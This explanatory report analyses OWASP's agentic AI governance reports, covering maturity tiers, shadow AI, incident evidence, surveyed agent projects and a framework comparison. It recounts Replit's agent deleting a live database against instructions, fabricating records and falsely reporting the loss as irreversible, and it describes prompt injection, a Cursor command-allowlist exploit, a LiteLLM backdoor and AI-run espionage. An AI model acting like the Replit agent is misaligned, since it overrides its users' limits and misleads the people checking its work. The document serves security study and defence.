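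Sotiropoulos makes a similar argument in CyberMaterial's *OWASP launches Agentic Research Council*. He recommends moving from a human in the loop to a human "on the loop", who oversees the system while software checks individual actions against policy. CyberMaterial also cites an April 2026 preprint, which argues that examining agents one at a time is not enough, because several together can behave in ways nobody could foresee when designing them. For example, the shop's agent might approve a refund whenever the supplier accepts the return, while the supplier's agent accepts a return whenever the shop has approved the refund. Each rule is reasonable, but a customer who got a false claim past either agent would get it past both. Employees reviewing single transactions might notice nothing odd, but continuous monitoring could detect the rise in refunds.

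Level 3 is only a minimum. The shop's kill switch stops its own agent, but the supplier's agent may keep acting on what it has already received.

### Finding shadow AI

The 2026 edition's advice on shadow AI starts with discovery, because a company can't place an agent in the matrix if it doesn't know the agent exists. VPN Central's list of what to look for includes personal agents, browser assistants, coding tools and automated workflows that staff set up without approval.

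AT0 is an odd tier because it depends mostly on whether the company knows about the agent. An employee's unapproved coding agent is AT0 until the security team finds it. It then becomes AT4 even though its capabilities haven't changed, so AT0's low number doesn't mean the agent is low-risk. Banning agents altogether may push more of them into this tier.

To show how common the problem is, the edition cites an IBM figure that only 37% of organisations have a policy to detect shadow AI. The number almost certainly comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which studied 600 organisations. All of them had suffered a data breach, so they may differ from companies in general. IBM's announcement of the study uses the broader phrase "to manage AI or detect shadow AI", so some of the 37% may have a general AI policy but no means of detection. The figure is decent evidence that many companies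 lack even a written policy, but it doesn't measure how much shadow AI they have.

The edition's adoption figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tan (2026), in *Where Enterprises are Actually Adopting AI*, drew on the firm's internal data and conversations with executives, partly to dispute a widely quoted claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail. TechInformed's *Enterprise AI gains traction but readiness lags* reports that the firm found 29% of the Fortune 500 and about 19% of the Global 2000 were live, paying customers of a leading AI start-up. The firm counted a company only if it had signed a contract at senior level, turned a pilot into a paid deployment, and begun live use. Coding was by far the most common use.

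These shares measure purchases from start-ups, and the products needn't be agents. They leave out shadow AI, because a tool the company doesn't know about has no senior-level contract. They probably also miss companies that use only the AI features of an established supplier such as Microsoft. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and benefits when adoption looks strong, although its definition of adoption is stricter than a company's own report that it uses AI.

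The two figures measure different things at different companies, so the difference between them does not measure a governance gap. A survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives more direct evidence. The Alliance's *Strata survey finds that enterprises are in time to trust phase* reports that 21% of organisations keep a real-time inventory of their agents, and only 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so it too has a commercial interest, but the survey questions at least concern agents and the ability to oversee them.

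### Whether companies can use the model

The matrix has nine tiers and five levels, which makes 45 cells and seems like a lot for a tool meant to simplify decisions. Sotiropoulos defends it by saying that security teams already receive more guidance than they can use, and that each new document adds to a "cognitive tax". He wants a company to find its most advanced agents, start with the riskiest, and decide whether to improve its controls or restrict the agents. CyberMaterial reports that he intends companies to use the scheme immediately, without waiting for formal standards bodies.

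He is mostly right about the cells. A company at level 1 can ignore the 36 cells for other levels, and of the remaining nine it needs only those for the agents it runs. If the shop has an office assistant and a refund agent, it has two cells to look up. Deciding a company's level is harder, because one of its agents may have a named owner while another has none.

The need for an inventory is a more serious difficulty. If only about a fifth of organisations have an up-to-date one, most will be choosing their "most advanced agent" from an incomplete list, and an agent that nobody approved could well be the riskiest. The list also goes out of date. An in-house agent moves from AT5 to AT6 when it loads an outside tool, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. A company with a partial inventory can still use the model to restrict the agents it knows about while it looks for the rest.

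Companies also grade themselves on the matrix. Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* describes two organisations that both claim level 3, one on the word of its own testers and the other after an independent assessment with published evidence. The matrix puts them in the same cell. Saleme proposes a third scale for the quality of the evidence, from reading a system's documentation up to attacking it repeatedly under controlled conditions. A company could then claim no more than its tests had shown. For example, a firm that had checked only how a payment system responds to a request couldn't claim that the system enforces a spending limit, because it hadn't watched a payment go through.

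This objection matters most when someone outside the company relies on the score. The shop's managers can use a rough but honest self-assessment to decide whether to restrict the refund agent, but an insurer or a large customer should want proof. *The CASE Framework* (2026) similarly criticizes existing maturity models in general for measuring only whether governance processes exist. That is less true of OWASP's level 3, which requires working tools such as kill switches, but a company could install a kill switch and never test it.

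The model came out in June 2026, and no company has yet taken it through a full audit cycle. Untested models are common in this field, and *AgentStripes* (2026) describes a comparable one, AI-ZTMM, which experts have reviewed but no organisation has applied. For now the boundaries between green, yellow and red are based on the authors' judgement. They seem reasonable at the extremes, such as AT8 at level 0, but are more open to doubt in the middle, where nobody has compared the incident rates of companies in neighbouring cells.

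## The evidence behind the report and how it was received

The 2026 edition has stronger evidence for the risks of agents than for its maturity model, because it replaces many of the plausible threats in the 2025 edition with recorded incidents and software flaws.

### From plausible threats to recorded incidents

When Zenity advertised its session with the report's authors, it wrote that most risks from agents were "still hypothetical" in 2025. Cycode, which sells software security, wrote in its guide *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that 2025 was the year agents "started breaking things in production". Timing explains much of the difference. EchoLeak became public in June 2025, and a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July. OWASP published version 1.0 of the report on 5 August, which left little time to use either case.

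The newer evidence varies in strength. Much of it consists of CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. Help Net Security highlights a flaw in software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Hundreds of thousands of developers used the affected software, and the flaw has a severity rating of 9.6 out of 10. The rating describes how much damage an attack could do, but doesn't show that one happened. The postmark-mcp package is stronger evidence because its publisher distributed the malicious version.

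Some categories of the Top 10 also have more evidence than others. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives an example for each category in the December 2025 list. Seven of the examples name a product or a specific attack, such as EchoLeak for goal hijacking, but those for cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust are only general descriptions.

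Evidence drawn from advisories tends to miss failures that depend on people, so it can't show that such failures are rare. An employee who approves a fraudulent payment on an agent's advice may never find out why it looked safe, and the mistake wouldn't produce a CVE, because CVEs record flaws in software.

The categories also overlap. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten, so one incident can count as evidence for several categories, and a long list of incidents under every heading is less varied than it looks.

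### The survey of 53 agent projects

For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected data on 53 agent projects from GitHub, a website where developers publish and maintain code. VPN Central dates the data to April 2026. Of the 53 projects, 28 are coding agents, including the five that grew fastest: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex, Cline and Aider.

The share of coding agents depends on which projects OWASP chose to track. A survey based on GitHub, a site for developers, will probably include many developer tools and miss the assistants that companies buy as part of office software. The adoption figures from Andreessen Horowitz are better evidence that coding leads in business, because they come from purchases.

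Help Net Security also lists the five projects that have published the most security advisories, which are notices about flaws in their own software.

| Project | What it is | Security advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | A platform for automating workflows | 57 |
| Claude Code | A coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | A framework for autonomous agents | 15 |
| Dify | A platform for building AI applications | 13 |
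| Roo-Code | A coding agent | 11 |

The number of advisories depends on how closely people examine a project, so this isn't a reliable list of the least safe projects. An advisory appears only after someone has found and reported a flaw and the project has decided to publish it. Suppose two projects each contain 40 flaws. Researchers study the popular one closely and find 20, while hardly anyone looks at the other and only two are found. If both projects publish and fix every flaw found, the popular one has ten times as many advisories but 20 flaws left, while the other has 38.

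The survey's data fit this explanation. VPN Central reports that the number of advisories seems to follow adoption and community activity, not only a project's autonomy. n8n and AutoGPT each have about 183,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026). The article classes AutoGPT as fully autonomous and n8n as semi-autonomous, yet n8n has almost four times as many advisories. Stars can't explain that gap either, but n8n's six years of development and more than 570 releases gave people more code to examine and more time to examine it.

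The counts help companies decide which projects to watch. A company that runs n8n should expect frequent advisories and assign someone to read them and install the fixes. If a project has no advisories, the company should find out whether anyone is looking for flaws in it and whether its developers publish the ones they know about.

Keeping up with new releases may be difficult. Seven of the projects release a new version daily or faster, and the quickest, trycua/cua, averaged one every eight hours. A company that took a day to review a version of trycua/cua would be three versions behind by the time it finished. It could review only some releases, but it would then need to know quickly which ones fixed a security flaw.

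### Replit and the case for joining safety and security

Replit's agent deleted the database although its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. It then made up thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion couldn't be reversed. No attacker was involved. According to Help Net Security, the 2026 edition uses the case to argue against separate teams for AI safety (preventing harm that a system causes by itself) and AI security (preventing attacks) once agents act on live data.

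The agent could delete the database because its permissions allowed it to. An attacker who took over the agent through prompt injection would have had the same permissions. Removing them would have prevented both the accident and such an attack, so the edition treats preventing accidents and preventing attacks as one job.

The point about permissions is right, because if the agent had worked on a copy of the database, neither its own mistake nor an attacker's instruction could have destroyed the original. Legal duties sometimes apply to both mistakes and attacks as well. DORA required the German bank to report its deleted records even though nobody had attacked it.

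A control that works against accidents may not work as well against attacks. Another of the edition's examples is a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool that let its agent run a list of approved commands without asking. Such a list is a sensible precaution against accidents, because harmless commands are unlikely to do damage. But the flaw let an attacker change the agent's working environment so that the approved commands ran the attacker's code. The list then made the attack easier, because the agent didn't have to ask before running them.

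Testing differs for the same reason. Running an agent on many ordinary tasks shows how often it makes mistakes but, like the refund agent's clean record, reveals little about how it would respond to an attacker. A company needs people who are good at each kind of test, whichever department they work in.

Cyber Security News reports that the edition recommends governance, monitoring and incident response that cover both attacks and agents' own mistakes. The case for a single structure is strongest just after something goes wrong. When the bank's staff discovered the problem at 9 a.m., they couldn't have known which of the two had caused it. If the bank had separate procedures, one team might have waited for the other while the agent went on deleting records.

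A company can do that without merging its departments. It needs one person who controls the agent's permissions and can stop it, and one procedure for the first response. Specialists can work out the cause afterwards. Replit's user also needed a way to check the backups without relying on the agent, because the agent's report about them was false, and restricting its permissions would not have prevented that.

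### Who attacked LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a software package that passes requests from applications to language models. Several agent frameworks depend on it, including CrewAI and Microsoft's GraphRAG, so a company can run LiteLLM without having chosen it. In March 2026 an attacker added a backdoor to two versions and published them on PyPI, the public library from which developers install Python software. The backdoor was available for about three hours, and Help Net Security counts nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. The number of victims is probably much smaller, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

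According to Help Net Security's article on the 2026 edition, the attacker was an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. In February it exploited badly configured automation in several open-source projects. In March it used the same kind of weakness at Aqua Security to steal the credential for publishing LiteLLM, and then released the backdoored versions. Help Net Security reports that the bot needed no human direction after its launch. It also says that people downloaded the bot with the update, which confuses the attacker with the software it planted.

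Other public reports describe signs of human direction and attribute the LiteLLM backdoor to a hacking group known as TeamPCP. Both accounts may be partly right, since a bot could have carried out the February break-ins and people could have taken over by March. Anyone who holds a stolen credential can use it, so evidence that the first stage was autonomous is only weak evidence that the second was too. The victims' records show what the attacker did, but not whether a person or a model decided to do it. The attacker's speed is little help in telling which, because ordinary scripts are also fast.

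It is often more informative to estimate how much of an attack AI carried out. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites Anthropic's disclosure of a cyber espionage campaign that used its Claude Code agent. Anthropic reported that AI executed 80–90% of the operations by itself, leaving the rest to people.

The LiteLLM case is therefore poor evidence that attackers no longer need people, but it is good evidence that agents depend on software their deployers rarely examine. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided the backdoor, whoever was behind it. The company would need an exception for urgent fixes, which the delay would also hold back.

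### Reception of the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition seems to have attracted less notice than the Initiative's developer guide or its Top 10. Infosecurity Magazine's summer 2025 article on the developer guide doesn't mention the governance report, which came out about a week after the guide. In December OWASP listed the report among the companion resources to the Top 10, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues mentioned it in passing among the Initiative's earlier documents. Companies may have read the report without writing about it.

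OWASP lists a session by two of the report's authors, Keren Katz and Rock Lambros, on the risks, governance and global regulation of agents, though the undated listing doesn't show which edition they drew on. Sotiropoulos presented the Initiative's wider work in a talk whose slides NIST hosts on its website. This put the work in front of an important audience, but it isn't a NIST endorsement.

The Top 10 received much more attention. SC Media ran a feature on it within weeks, *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*. Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, published its own explanation, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, which tells executives that boards are already asking how they will prove control over agents. Elevate Consult, the consultancy that summarised the 2025 edition, also covered the newer list in its *Agentic AI Security Solutions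 OWASP 2026 Guide*, which invites readers to book a call about how ready their company is.

This difference probably arises because a security company can match a product to each of the ten named risks, while a review of laws and frameworks gives it less to sell. The guides are good evidence that companies use the Top 10's terms to sell security products and advice, but they don't show whether customers became safer.

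Academic authors have also paid more attention to the Top 10. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a September survey of security research, cites it in a discussion of standards, along with OWASP's older list for language models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* names it as one of three early examples of governance for agents, with Singapore's framework and NIST's standards initiative.

Raji and Bashir count only Singapore's framework as dedicated to agents, although both editions of the OWASP report had come out by the time they wrote in July 2026. They may have overlooked the report or decided that it didn't qualify. Leaving out the 2025 edition would be reasonable, since it mainly describes rules that other bodies wrote. The 2026 edition could more reasonably be called a framework because it includes a maturity model.

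Even one of the report's own contributors built on other documents in *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software platform for governing agents while they run. The platform is organised around the functions in NIST's framework, with a technical method for each. To measure risk, for example, it combines OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities with one from the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre. Engineers who build such a platform need methods they can turn into software, and a report for managers contains few.

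### Reception of the 2026 edition

Help Net Security's coverage of the 2026 edition concentrated on incidents and prompt injection, while Cyber Security News focused on the surveyed projects. VPN Central gave more space to agent identity, meaning the accounts and credentials an agent uses, and reports that OWASP considers identity the new "control plane" for agents. A company that doesn't know which agent uses which credential can't easily limit what the agent does or shut it off.

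These articles mostly summarise the edition and do little to test its claims. They also contain small errors that a reader could attribute to OWASP. Cyber Security News refers to AutoGPT only as "Gravitas", which is part of its developer's name. Help Net Security calls every project on its list of advisories a semi-autonomous framework or a coding agent, although Cyber Security News classes AutoGPT as fully autonomous. The edition itself is the more reliable source for any particular number or classification.

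Specialists made more probing criticisms. Saleme, for example, objected that companies grade themselves on the maturity model. Companies with a commercial interest, including Zenity, did much of the promotion. The coverage shows that the edition reached security professionals, but it is weak evidence that companies changed how they run their agents, because none of it follows a company that applied the advice.

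### A comparison of 16 frameworks

A more systematic assessment of the Initiative's work came out in March 2026, three months before the 2026 edition. Nguyen and colleagues at Crew Scaler, an organisation that was waiting for charitable status, scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The Initiative came first, with 65.3% coverage. They wrote the paper in response to a request for information from NIST.

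For each threat, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. Coverage is the share of threats on which it scored at least 2. The Initiative's documents ranked first, but they scored 3 on only 28 of the 193 threats, or about one in seven. They scored 2 on 98 and 1 on the remaining 67, so they counted as covering 126. Their average was about 1.8, below the paper's minimum expected score of 2.

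The Initiative's lead is also narrow. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office and ATFAA-SHIELD, a security framework by two Amazon employees, tied for second place with 62.2%, or 120 threats. If a stricter scorer had given the Initiative a 1 instead of a 2 on seven threats, it would have dropped to third. Several lower-ranked frameworks had little chance of scoring well because they predate the common use of agents. One, a guide to accountability in US federal agencies, dates from 2021.

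The 65.3% is a joint score for five documents: a catalogue of threats, a guide to threat modelling, security controls for developers and operators, the Top 10, and a document on governance and regulation, which is almost certainly the 2025 edition of "State of Agentic AI Security and Governance". Most of the remedies that Nguyen and colleagues praise are technical, such as credentials that expire quickly and checks on what an agent writes to its memory. The score is very weak evidence about the governance report's quality.

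The list of threats also has problems. The researchers wrote an 86-chapter description of agent systems and had a generative AI model work out how someone might attack each part. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats, which they organised into the final 193. They relied on one person for the first expert review, and that person's stated qualification is a certificate in agentic AI from NVIDIA. The description gives NVIDIA's software its own section, so the list may suit companies that use NVIDIA's products better than it suits other companies.

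Each of the 193 threats counts equally, whether or not anyone has carried it out, and according to the paper the items are plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed ones. The benchmark thus has the weakness that the 2026 edition was meant to correct in its predecessor. The weighting is also odd, because injection accounts for only seven of the 193 items, although most of the incidents in the 2026 edition involve prompt injection.

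The claim in the paper's abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category of threat can't be correct, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all the threats must cover at least that share of at least one category. The ranking is best read as a rough sign that the Initiative's documents are among the broadest available. The paper's description of what those documents leave out is more useful than the percentage.

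Nguyen and colleagues find gaps in the Initiative's treatment of attacks on graphics processors, agents that keep learning by trial and error while in use, and certain specialised planning methods. They also find little on attacks that exploit streaming, where a system sends an answer piece by piece before a filter can check the whole. An online shop that buys a refund agent can leave most of these problems to its suppliers.

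The shop should worry more about non-determinism, which the Initiative covers only moderately. An agent can treat the same refund claim differently on two occasions, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that it will pass again. The shop would have to repeat its tests and keep checking the agent's decisions after launch. None of the 16 frameworks scores well in this category, where the Defense Department's toolkit has the highest average, at 1.68.

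The Initiative's documents also scored better on threats that Nguyen and colleagues assign to system design (2.05 on average) than on those they assign to operation (1.64). The 2026 edition came out too late for them to include. It might have narrowed the gap, because it puts much more weight on monitoring agents while they work and stopping them quickly.
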